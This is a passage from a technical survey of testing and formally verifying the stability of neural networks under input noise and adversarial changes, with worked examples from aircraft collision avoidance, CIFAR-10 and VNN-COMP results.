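For 3,072 inputs and noise five times as long as the shortest attack, this probability is less than one in 10²⁷. Sutton and colleagues attacked one standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and succeeded on 94.2 per cent of the images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, up to ten times as long as the attack, and only 2.5 per cent of the images ever changed label.

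The two papers describe the same geometry. By Ford and colleagues' formula, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has to be about 24 times as long as the shortest attack to cause an error once in a hundred tries, so noise only five or ten times as long almost never causes one. The formula also implies that an absence of errors in noise is weak evidence that no adversarial inputs are nearby, although frequent errors are good evidence that some are. If the error rate at σ = 0.1 falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.48.

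Studies disagree over whether training on random noise protects networks against adversarial attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a much larger one on an artificial image task with practically unlimited training data, where most of the remaining adversarial errors were near the true boundary between classes. Sutton and colleagues found that noise training on CIFAR-10 hardly reduced vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. The largest comparison supports Sutton and colleagues. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets, and those trained on random noise had almost no accuracy left under strong attacks. Training on noise is therefore not a defence against adversarial attacks on ordinary image data.

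### Should a stability requirement cover the worst case?

With a worst-case requirement, engineers don't need to know how the noise is distributed. If no input change within δ moves the output by more than ε, then no noise within δ does either. The requirement also covers drift and shared faults, which a test with independent random noise would miss. For small networks, engineers can prove that the network meets the requirement.

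This argument holds only if δ is large enough, in the right norm, to contain the noise. A Euclidean bound of δ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image gives no guarantee for noise with σ = 0.1, because nearly all such noise vectors have a Euclidean norm of about 5.5.

The argument against such a requirement is that meeting it takes effort, and often lowers accuracy, to guard against events that will not happen. *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, by Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), calls adversarial training "overly conservative" for this reason. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the related argument that security researchers who study a kind of attack should be able to name at least one realistic situation in which somebody would carry it out. Such a situation is hard to name if a sensor is wired directly to the computer and nobody can tamper with either.

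Which argument is stronger depends largely on the number of inputs. In the collision-avoidance model, the worst case is at most about twice the typical effect of noise, so covering it adds little difficulty. Somebody could also forge the other aircraft's altitude report, which is another reason to cover the worst case. For a camera with 150,000 input values, the worst case can be hundreds of times the typical effect, so a worst-case requirement makes sense mainly if an attacker can alter the scene or the image, or if a fault could push many pixels in a harmful direction together.

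### Probabilistic robustness

Robey and colleagues propose an intermediate test. For an input x with correct label y, they draw random changes to x from a chosen distribution and measure how often the network still returns y. The input passes at tolerance ρ if that probability is at least 1 − ρ, so with ρ = 0.01 the network must be right on at least 99 per cent of the changed copies. As ρ approaches zero, the requirement approaches the worst case. Because the test uses the correct label, it measures robustness in EASA's sense. Using the network's own answer for x instead of y would give a probabilistic version of stability.

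They also proved, for a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes of data, that allowing any fixed ρ above zero and up to one half reduces accuracy by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the reduction from covering every change does not shrink. Their training method draws randomly changed copies of each image and reduces the network's average loss on the worst fraction ρ of them. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the resulting network classified 93.8 per cent of noisy images correctly, against 84.2 per cent for standard adversarial training. Under attack, it classified only 0.7 per cent correctly, against 47.1 per cent for adversarial training. At ρ = 0.01, 88.6 per cent of images passed, nearly six points more than with the next best method.

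PRBench seems to reverse this ranking. Its main finding is that adversarial training also gives the best results under noise, so separate methods for noise may have little practical use. But its noise scores count only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added, and adversarially trained networks classify fewer clean images correctly. Multiplying each score by the accuracy on clean images gives the approximate share of all images that stay correct. The table shows this share for one network design on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about the limit used in training) and up to 0.12. All figures are percentages.

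| Training | Clean images | Under strong attack | Noise 0.03, of initially correct | Noise 0.03, of all | Noise 0.12, of initially correct | Noise 0.12, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 92.6 | 47.1 | 44.6 |
| On uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 93.3 | 70.5 | 66.4 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 88.7 | 68.3 | 61.4 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 49.2 | 99.6 | 83.5 | 94.9 | 79.5 |

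At the noise level the networks were trained for, noise training is about ten points ahead of adversarial training when all images are counted. At four times that level, adversarial training is 13 points ahead. A worst-case method therefore does protect against noise, including noise beyond its own δ, but it is less accurate when the noise is small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues exclude the other images because they argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. That is reasonable for judging robustness alone, but a user also cares how many answers are right.

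Two members of the PRBench team have since helped develop a training method aimed at noise. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) search for adversarial examples as usual but give the most extreme ones less weight. On CIFAR-10, with noise of scale 0.2, the network kept 80.6 per cent of its correct answers, against 77.0 per cent for standard adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images was about the same, so the gain does not come from counting only the images each network classified correctly without noise. Accuracy under attack fell from 45.8 to 32.5 per cent. At noise of scale 0.1, the gain was only 0.3 points, so for milder noise the method loses much protection against attack and barely improves robustness to noise.

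Engineers who use probabilistic robustness must justify both the tolerance and the noise distribution. Even a tolerance of 1 per cent can allow a large risk of error over many readings. Suppose that an encounter only just meets it and that the collision-avoidance model reads its sensors once a second, with fresh noise each time. The probability of at least one wrong advisory within a minute is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 per cent. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods accepts a probabilistic test, in which a network passes if the estimated probability of a violation is below a critical level set beforehand.

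The distribution used in testing is harder to justify, because sensor errors in real use may not follow it. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate of robustness for when the distribution is unknown. The less engineers know about the distribution, the closer a cautious estimate has to be to the worst case.

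## How is output deviation measured by testing?

To test stability, an engineer runs the trained model on pairs of nearby inputs and measures how far apart the two outputs are. Unlike an accuracy test, this needs no correct answers, so any recorded input can serve as a starting point, including months of sensor logs that no expert has labelled. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set δ for each input from the sensor's specification or from recorded noise, and set ε.
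2. Choose test points across the operating domain.
3. Make changed copies of each test point, with every change within δ.
4. Run the model on each test point and its copies, and record how far the output moves.
5. Compare the deviations with ε.

### Choosing δ and ε

A sensor's specified accuracy can mean different things. An altimeter "accurate to 25 feet" may never be off by more than 25 feet, or it may be within 25 feet 95 per cent of the time. In the second case, if the errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation is about 13 feet, and one reading in a thousand is off by more than 42 feet. A δ of 25 feet then excludes the errors of one reading in twenty.

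The chance that at least one sensor exceeds its δ grows with the number of sensors. If four sensors with independent errors each stay within their δ 95 per cent of the time, all four do so together only 81 per cent of the time. For all four to stay within their δ 99 per cent of the time, each has to do so about 99.75 per cent of the time.

Engineers who record sensor noise need not assume that it follows a normal distribution. They can record the sensor while a more accurate instrument measures the same quantity, subtract one record from the other and take a high percentile of the differences. The recording has to be long enough to capture the errors that matter, since ten minutes of data cannot show a drift that builds up over months.

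Some requirements express δ as a percentage. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a talk on networks that replace slower calculations, illustrates stability with inputs that may vary by 5 per cent of their value. A percentage suits sensors whose error grows with the reading, but not the relative altitude in the collision-avoidance model. There, 5 per cent is 30 feet at a relative altitude of 600 feet but only one foot at 20 feet, where the advisory matters most and the altimeters are no more accurate.

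The tolerance ε depends on how much deviation the rest of the system can handle. In Ducoffe's example, the output has to stay between a lower and an upper limit, which need not be equally far from the original output. An estimate of braking distance might be allowed to rise by 10 per cent but fall by only 2, because an underestimate is more dangerous. For a classifier's scores, ε = 0.05 ensures that the label cannot change if the two highest scores differ by more than 0.1.

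Engineers have to fix ε before they see the results, because otherwise they could make any model pass by setting ε just above the largest deviation found. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods requires organisations to set thresholds before the assessment and to justify them. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start of a project has to set one during development, based on a baseline performance evaluation.

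### Choosing test points and changes

The choice of test points depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate how often violations will occur in service, engineers need test points in the same proportions as in service. To find violations, they do better to add extra points where violations are likely, such as corner cases and encounters near a decision boundary. They can do both, but they should count the results separately, because the extra points would distort the estimated rate.

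The collision-avoidance model has few enough inputs to test on a grid. Ten values for each of its four numerical inputs give 10,000 encounters for each advisory already in force, and a hundred values give 100 million. A model that takes camera images has far too many inputs for a grid, so engineers have to start from recorded or simulated images.

Testing many different points is usually better than testing many noisy copies of a few. The network with two ReLU units from the discussion of EASA's formula is an example. Its output rises from 0 to 1 within 0.3 feet as the relative altitude passes zero. If the altitude error is equally likely to be anywhere between −25 and +25 feet, a test with 3,000 random altitudes and one noisy copy of each should include about 12 pairs that cross the step. A test with 100 altitudes and 30 copies of each has the same number of trials, but a 19 per cent chance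 of missing the step completely because no altitude lies within 25 feet of it.

Random noise is the obvious way to change the inputs, but it rarely comes near the worst case when a model has many of them. With four sensor inputs, engineers can also test all 16 combinations in which every sensor's error is at its positive or negative limit. ISO/IEC require testing each kind of change separately, where possible, and testing meaningful combinations.

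### What the measures hide

Each common measure of deviation leaves something out.

| Measure | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation | The biggest output change in any trial | How often changes of that size occur |
| Mean deviation | The average size of the output change | Rare large changes |
| 99th percentile | The size that 99 per cent of the changes do not exceed | How bad the remaining 1 per cent are |
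| Absolute deviation | The change in the output's own unit | Whether the change is large for that output |
| Relative deviation | The change divided by the original output, or by the width of the output's range | The size of the change in real units |
| Ratio | The output change divided by the input change | Whether either change is large enough to matter |
| Flip rate | The share of changed copies that receive a different label | Movement in the scores, and how serious each flip is |

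Suppose that a score moves by 0.002 in 995 of 1,000 trials and by 0.4 in the other five. The mean deviation is 0.004 and the 99th percentile is 0.002, both well below a tolerance of ε = 0.05, but the largest deviation is eight times the tolerance. If a requirement covers every change within δ, only the largest deviation counts. The largest deviation never decreases as trials are added, so a comparison of two models is fair only if both are tested with the same number of trials.

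Relative deviation is unreliable when the predicted value is near zero. A change of 2 deaths per 100,000 is 1 per cent of a predicted rate of 200 but half of a predicted rate of 4. The MLEAP Consortium's report for EASA warns that some relative measures of a model's error can involve division by zero. It also lists a measure that avoids this problem by expressing the largest error as a percentage of the width of the range in which the system operates. The same method works for deviations between two outputs.

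*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines separate measures for accuracy and stability under changed inputs. For a network f, an input x with correct label y, and a changed copy x′, accuracy under change is the probability that f(x′) = y, and stability is the probability that f(x′) = f(x). The paper applies the stability measure to ImageNet photographs with ten kinds of small change, such as noise, brightness and rotation.

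"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" defines the "flip probability" as the share of comparisons in which the network's label changes. Some kinds of change are harder than others, so the paper divides this share by the share for AlexNet, an older network, to get the "flip rate". A network with a flip rate of 50 per cent flips half as often as AlexNet, which may still be very often. For noise, the paper compares each changed image with the clean one. For gradual changes, such as a slow rotation, it compares each frame with the one before, so a label that changes once during the rotation counts as one flip and a label that flickers counts as many.

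### Slopes and the CLEVER score

When the input change is very small, the ratio of output change to input change becomes a slope. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each input, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them. For small changes, the slopes act like the weights of a linear score. If a score has slopes of 2, −1, 0.5 and 0.5 on four scaled inputs and each input can change by 0.01, the score can change by up to about 0.04.

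Engineers without access to the weights can estimate each slope by a finite difference:

slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

Here h is a small step in one input, with the others unchanged. This takes two model runs per input, so 8 runs for the collision-avoidance model and 300,000 for a camera image with 150,000 values.

The measured slope can depend heavily on the step size h. In the middle of the steep rise of the two-unit network, a step of 0.01 on the scaled input gives a slope of 50, while a step of 0.00001 gives the true slope of 10,000. At 15 feet above the rise, the slope is exactly zero, yet an altitude error of 25 feet can still take the output from 1 to 0. To establish stability, engineers therefore need the largest slope anywhere within δ of the input, which is the local Lipschitz constant, rather than a single slope.

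*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to estimate robustness called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). It is based on the gap g between the score of the reported label and that of another label. If the gap cannot shrink by more than L per unit of input change, then no change smaller than g/L can switch the reported label to the other one.

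To estimate L, they drew 1,024 random points around the input, computed the size of the gap's gradient at each and kept the largest value. They repeated this 500 times. Even the largest of the 500 maxima is probably below the true maximum, so they used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the maxima of samples. If a quantity has an upper limit, the distribution of such maxima typically approaches a reverse Weibull distribution, which ends at that limit. They fitted this distribution to the 500 maxima and used its end point as the estimate of L. The CLEVER score is g divided by this estimate, capped at the radius within which they drew the points.

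Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the shortest successful attacks on 11 networks. The score estimates a distance within which no change to the input changes the label, so every successful attack should be longer than the score. This held for one CIFAR-10 network, where the average score was 0.072 and the average attack length was 0.195. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, one attack was shorter than the score on 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on the target label. The score overestimated the safe distance for those images, though usually only slightly, according to Weng and colleagues.

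They also tested an older method that computes slopes between pairs of random points. On the same CIFAR-10 network, this method estimated an average safe distance of 2.5 when the attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, but the attack succeeded at 0.37. The method probably overestimated the distance because the line between two random points seldom runs in the steepest direction when a network has thousands of inputs.

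Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He described a network that first rounds each input to one of 255 levels. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero and the score is as high as it can be, even though the network is as easy to fool as it was without rounding. The jumps between levels violate CLEVER's assumption of a finite Lipschitz constant, but Goodfellow showed that replacing them with very steep ramps satisfies the assumption and causes the same failure.

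Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by replacing such a step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This works if the tester knows the step is there. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows the cause can correct for it. He was more worried about rounding errors inside the computer, which can also turn gradients into zeros without warning.

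*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compares CLEVER's estimates of L with exact values on small networks. The estimates were on average 37 per cent too low for networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, and 28 per cent too high for networks trained on artificial data. An L that is 37 per cent too low makes the safe distance 59 per cent too long. Using the largest sampled gradient instead gave values that were 42 and 33 per cent too low respectively, so the extreme-value fit helped only slightly on the digits.

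*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) tested CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant on networks with a single input, where sampling should be easiest. The estimates were about 1 per cent too low on average, but once, during the training of a network with 3,000 hidden units, CLEVER gave 127 when the true value was 2.45. Without the exact method, it would have been impossible to tell whether the problem was in the network or the estimate.

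### How many trials are enough?

If a test finds no violation in n independent trials, the violation rate p may still be above zero. The probability of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no violations in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.001. If the true rate were higher, a run without violations would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. With one violation, the limit rises to about 0.0016. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a violation.

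The limit holds only for the noise model and mix of test points used. If the real noise has more large errors than the simulated noise, the real rate may be much higher than 0.001. The trials also have to be independent. A test with 100 encounters and 30 noisy copies of each contains only 100 independent encounters. If none of them shows a violation, noise could still regularly change the advisory in up to 3 per cent of all encounters.

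Repeated testing also weakens the result. A model with a true violation rate of 0.001 has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation. If a team tests 20 such models and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64 per cent. The team can avoid this by retesting the chosen model on fresh data.

### Estimating rare violations

Violations of a robustness property may be too rare to find by ordinary sampling. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimated their probability by multi-level splitting, a method from 1951 that breaks one very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely ones.

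For a change of advisory, the method measures how close each noisy copy is to a violation with a number s. A suitable s is the highest score among the other advisories minus the score of the original one. It is negative as long as the advisory holds and reaches zero when the advisory changes. The algorithm starts with, say, 10,000 random noisy copies of an encounter and keeps the 1,000 with the highest s. It duplicates these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s below the lowest value among the 1,000. The result is a new sample from the worst tenth of all possible noise. The algorithm repeats this process until copies with s ≥ 0 are common.

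Each selection divides the probability by ten. If 30 per cent of the copies change the advisory after seven selections, the estimate is 0.1⁷ × 0.3, or 3 in 100 million. With 1,000 small steps per copy in each round, as in Webb and colleagues' main experiment, this takes about 70 million runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would need more than 3 billion to find a hundred violations. If no violation exists, s never reaches zero, and the algorithm stops and returns zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

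Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, taking about 3 seconds per property. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion draws took about 3 minutes per property and missed the eight rarest. By the formula above, finding no violation in 10 billion draws puts the rate below 3 in 10 billion. That bound is correct for those eight properties, even though the network can violate them.

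On a network with about 2 million weights, the method agreed with ordinary sampling and took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate instead of an hour. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its violation rate also fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. Testing only at the δ used in training, 0.1, would not have revealed this rise.

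An estimate of zero from splitting does not prove that there are no violations, because violations rarer than the chosen minimum probability can remain. Webb and colleagues say that the method may be unsuitable against an effective attacker, for whom the distance to the nearest violation matters more than how common violations are.

### The tests in the draft standard

ISO/IEC's draft covers most of these methods and groups them into five types of test.

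| Test | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | How much worse the model performs under unexpected conditions than under expected ones | Largest acceptable drop, set beforehand |
| Response to a chosen change | The share of test cases in which the model fails | Highest acceptable failure rate, set beforehand |
| Separability score, such as CLEVER | An estimate of the smallest change that alters the decision | None: for comparing models only |
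| Statistical reliability | The probability of a violation | Critical probability, set beforehand |
| Curvature | How simple the shape formed by the model's outputs is | None: for comparing models only |

Measuring a performance drop requires correct answers, and the result is more informative about new conditions than about small changes. Testing the response to a chosen change can be done without correct answers. For example, in CheckList, a method for testing language software, a tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to the end of a message, and checks whether the output stays the same.

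The draft compares the measured failure rate with the threshold, which is too lenient for small tests. A model with no failures in 100 cases would meet a threshold of 0.1 per cent, although its true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Comparing the upper confidence limit on the failure rate with the threshold would avoid this. A model would then need about 3,000 cases without a failure to pass.

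Its advice to use CLEVER-type scores only for comparing models is sensible given the criticism of CLEVER, but even comparisons can be misleading. In Goodfellow's example, a network that rounds its inputs would rank far above the same network without rounding.

Under statistical reliability, the draft lists multi-level splitting and a more recent simulation method by Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), which also generates samples of rare events. It also suggests measuring the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is low when one label has most of the probability, and treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. Low entropy is weak evidence of stability. If the two-unit network's output is read as the probability of "climb", the entropy is near zero at almost every altitude, including those where a one-foot error reverses the answer.

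The ISO/IEC draft also covers testing after development. It recommends checking whether the model still meets the thresholds when moved to different hardware or number formats. It requires organisations to collect representative data regularly during operation and test the model against the same thresholds. The Greek standards body listed the draft on 2 February 2026, with a closing date of 27 March.

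Testing can also come before an attempt at mathematical proof. A single violation found by testing shows that a model does not meet a worst-case requirement, which avoids the much greater effort of trying to prove that it does. *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) combines empirical and formal checks of stability to input noise.

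## How can a limit on output deviation be proved?

Tests, including sampled estimates such as the CLEVER score, cannot rule out violations among untested inputs. A proof has to cover every input within δ, and there are usually too many to run one by one. Programs called verifiers therefore calculate with sets of inputs at once.

### Stability as a maximisation

For an input x, the largest output change is

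D(x) = max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

The model meets the requirement at x if D(x) < ε. Testing a changed input gives only a lower limit on D(x), because D(x) is the largest possible deviation. A proof needs an upper limit. Ducoffe (2025), in *Introducing DECOMON*, a talk on Airbus's verification library, describes the usual method, which replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. If every output in the larger set deviates by less than ε, the model meets the requirement at x.

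For a classifier, the proof must bound the gap between the score of the reported label and the score of each other label. The label cannot change while every gap stays positive. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add a last layer that computes these gaps, so the same methods work for scores and labels. Many verification papers write ε for the size of the input change, which is δ in EASA's formula.

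A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to check by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the point (1, 0) the output is 1 − 1 = 0. If each input moves by at most 0.1, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both stay between 0.8 and 1.2. Both units therefore receive positive values and pass them on unchanged, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Since x₂ stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest deviation is 0.2. Verification methods differ in how close their limits come to this value and in how much computing they need.

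### Layer norms and intervals

The method that needs the least computation multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge a change. If each input moves by at most 0.1, each of the two sums moves by at most 0.2, a factor of 2. The ReLU units do not enlarge changes. The final subtraction can add the two changes together, for another factor of 2. The resulting limit is 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, twice the true value.

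In the Euclidean norm, each layer's factor is √2, and the product, 2, is exactly right for this network. But a box that extends 0.1 in each direction has corners at a Euclidean distance of about 0.14 from its center, so this gives a limit of about 0.28 for the box.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Euclidean layer norms to certify classifiers. The program computes the Lipschitz constant once per network, then takes only a few milliseconds per input to check that the gap between scores exceeds the constant times the radius. The check is fast but imprecise. On a CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 0.141, it certified 46.1 per cent of the test images, with rounding errors ignored. Attacks changed the label of at least 33.4 per cent, and neither method gave an answer for the remaining 20.5 per cent.

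Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every value, layer by layer. In the example, both sums lie in [0.8, 1.2], and so do the outputs of both units. The network's output is the difference between them, so it lies between 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This range is too wide because the method treats the two units as independent. The first unit outputs 1.2 only if x₁ is 1.1, and the second outputs 0.8 only if x₁ is 0.9, so both cannot happen at once.

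The overestimate grows with depth. Suppose ten layers repeat the same sum and difference, with biases that keep every unit positive. Two such layers together double each input, so ten enlarge the true range of each value 32 times. Interval propagation doubles the range at every layer, so the range it computes is 1,024 times as wide as the original.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids this by tracking how each value depends on the inputs. It bounds each value with two linear functions of x₁ and x₂, one from below and one from above, instead of two fixed numbers. In the example both units are active, so both functions equal 2x₂ and the limit is exactly 0.2.

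The method has to approximate when a unit's input can be positive or negative. Verification papers call such a unit an "unstable neuron", although the term has nothing to do with the stability of the output. Letting each input of the example move by 0.6 instead of 0.1 produces two of them. Each unit's input z now ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, and ReLU has a kink at zero inside that range. A straight line from one end of the range to the other lies above ReLU:

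ReLU(z) ≤ (11/12)(z + 0.2)

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. To find an upper limit on f, the verifier uses the upper line for the first unit, which has a positive sign, and a lower line for the second, which has a negative sign. With α = 1 this gives

f ≤ (11/12)(x₁ + x₂ + 0.2) − (x₁ − x₂)

The right side reaches its maximum of 1.3 at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6. Setting α = 11/12 cancels the x₁ terms and lowers the limit to 1.28, compared with the true maximum of 1.2.

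CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, does the same in deep networks. It starts at the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. At each ReLU it uses the upper or the lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient. To draw these lines, it needs the range of every unit's input. According to Ducoffe, these ranges can come from a quick forward pass, for example with intervals, or from CROWN itself, applied to the part of the network below that unit. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α to tighten the result, as in the step from 1.3 to 1.28.

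### Exact solvers and branch and bound

A ReLU unit is linear on either side of its kink, so an exact method only has to consider which side each unit is on. Mixed-integer programming expresses the choice with a variable a that may be only 0 or 1. For a unit with input z between l and u, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These conditions force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. A general-purpose solver can then maximise f over the inputs and the a's together. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) credits this encoding to Tjeng and colleagues. Satisfiability solvers instead search for an input that meets all the network's conditions but breaks the requirement. If they can show that no such input exists, they have proved the requirement.

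Twenty undecided units allow about a million combinations of sides, and 300 allow 2³⁰⁰. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Branch and bound combines case distinctions with cheap limits. The verifier first computes a limit for the whole problem. If that is not good enough, it splits the problem, computes a limit for each part, and splits again only the parts that remain open. Splitting on the two units of the example gives four cases:

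| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | f | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₂ | 1.2 |
| Positive | Negative | x₁ + x₂, with x₁ < x₂ | 1.2 |
| Negative | Positive | −(x₁ − x₂) | 0 |
| Negative | Negative | Impossible, because x₁ is at least 0.4 | – |

The second row is correct only if the verifier uses the condition x₁ < x₂. The box alone allows x₁ = 1.6 and x₂ = 0.6, which would give 2.2, a worse limit than before the split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that plain linear relaxation cannot carry such a condition through its calculation. β-CROWN includes the condition by adding a multiple of x₂ − x₁ to the function. Since x₂ − x₁ is positive in this case, x₁ + x₂ is at most x₁ + x₂ + β(x₂ − x₁) for any β ≥ 0. Setting β = 1 turns this into 2x₂, which is at most 1.2.

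A verifier can split the input region instead of the units. This works well for models with few inputs, but splitting on units is usually better for image networks.

| Method | Limit at δ = 0.1 | Limit at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms, maximum norm | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Product of layer norms, Euclidean norm | 0.28 | 1.70 |
| Interval propagation | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Linear relaxation, fixed slopes | 0.2 | 1.3 |
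| Linear relaxation, adjusted slopes | 0.2 | 1.28 |
| Mixed-integer programming or branch and bound | 0.2 | 1.2 |

### When the answer is "unknown"

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. All the methods in the table are sound, at least in theory, but only those in the last row are complete.

An incomplete method returns "unknown" when its limit is above ε but nobody has found a violation, so the model may be stable or unstable. If the requirement for the example is ε = 1.25 at δ = 0.6, interval propagation and linear relaxation both return "unknown", while branch and bound proves the requirement. With ε = 1.1, the first two methods still return "unknown", but the input (1, 0.6) gives an output of 1.2, which violates the requirement.

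Complete methods can also run out of time before reaching an answer, so verifiers usually try faster methods first. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) attack each test point, apply CROWN where the attack fails, and use a mixed-integer solver only for the points that remain undecided.

### From one point to the whole operating domain

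A local proof covers the inputs around one point x. Thousands of local proofs around recorded inputs leave the inputs between those regions uncovered. A global proof must bound the output change for every x in the operating domain and every x′ within δ of x.

One approach gives x to one copy of the network and x′ to a second copy, then maximises the difference between their outputs. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) links corresponding units of the two copies, since their values cannot be far apart, and uses linear relaxation to get a limit that is sound but not exact.

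The other approach divides the domain into boxes and computes the range of outputs for each. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example for users of its MATLAB software, applies this approach to one of the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a system that gives turning advisories to aircraft. The network has five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Dividing each input's range into twelve sections gives 12⁵ = 248,832 boxes. The software proved in 16 seconds that the advisory is constant within each of 35.5 per cent of the boxes, and in all of these it was "clear of conflict".

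The other 64.5 per cent stayed unproven, partly because the boxes are very coarse, about 5,000 feet long and 30 degrees wide, which makes the computed limits loose. Some boxes also contain a decision boundary, where the label really does change. Smaller boxes tighten the limits, but they can only shrink the area affected by decision boundaries.

Dividing the range of each of n inputs into k sections gives kⁿ boxes. For the ACAS Xu network, doubling the sections per input from 12 to 24 multiplies the number of boxes by 32, to about 8 million. A hundred sections per input would give 10 billion boxes, which would take about a week at the speed of the MathWorks run. For a camera image with 150,000 values, cutting each range in half gives 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes. Verifiers avoid much of the work by splitting only the boxes that remain unproven, but whole-domain proofs are still infeasible for image networks.

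A global proof needs overlapping boxes, because if the boxes only touch, two readings a foot apart can fall on either side of a border. MathWorks recommends 32 overlapping grids, each shifted by half a box along some of the inputs. The published code, however, appears to shift them by a whole box, which only repeats boxes already checked, and the largest score change was the same as with a single grid. A simpler method is to enlarge every box by δ on all sides before computing its output range, so that any x in the original box and any x′ within δ of it lie in the same enlarged box.

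### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. Each case has a network, a region of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit within which the verifier has to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in July 2026. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (93.8 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

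Almost a third of the cases come from a single set, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights. Without that set, the winner's share is 90.9 per cent. The results vary widely between sets:

| Set | Type of network | Weights | Inputs | Cases | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence filters | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
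| Collins, remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| VGG16, photographs | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs | Residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| ViT, photographs | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

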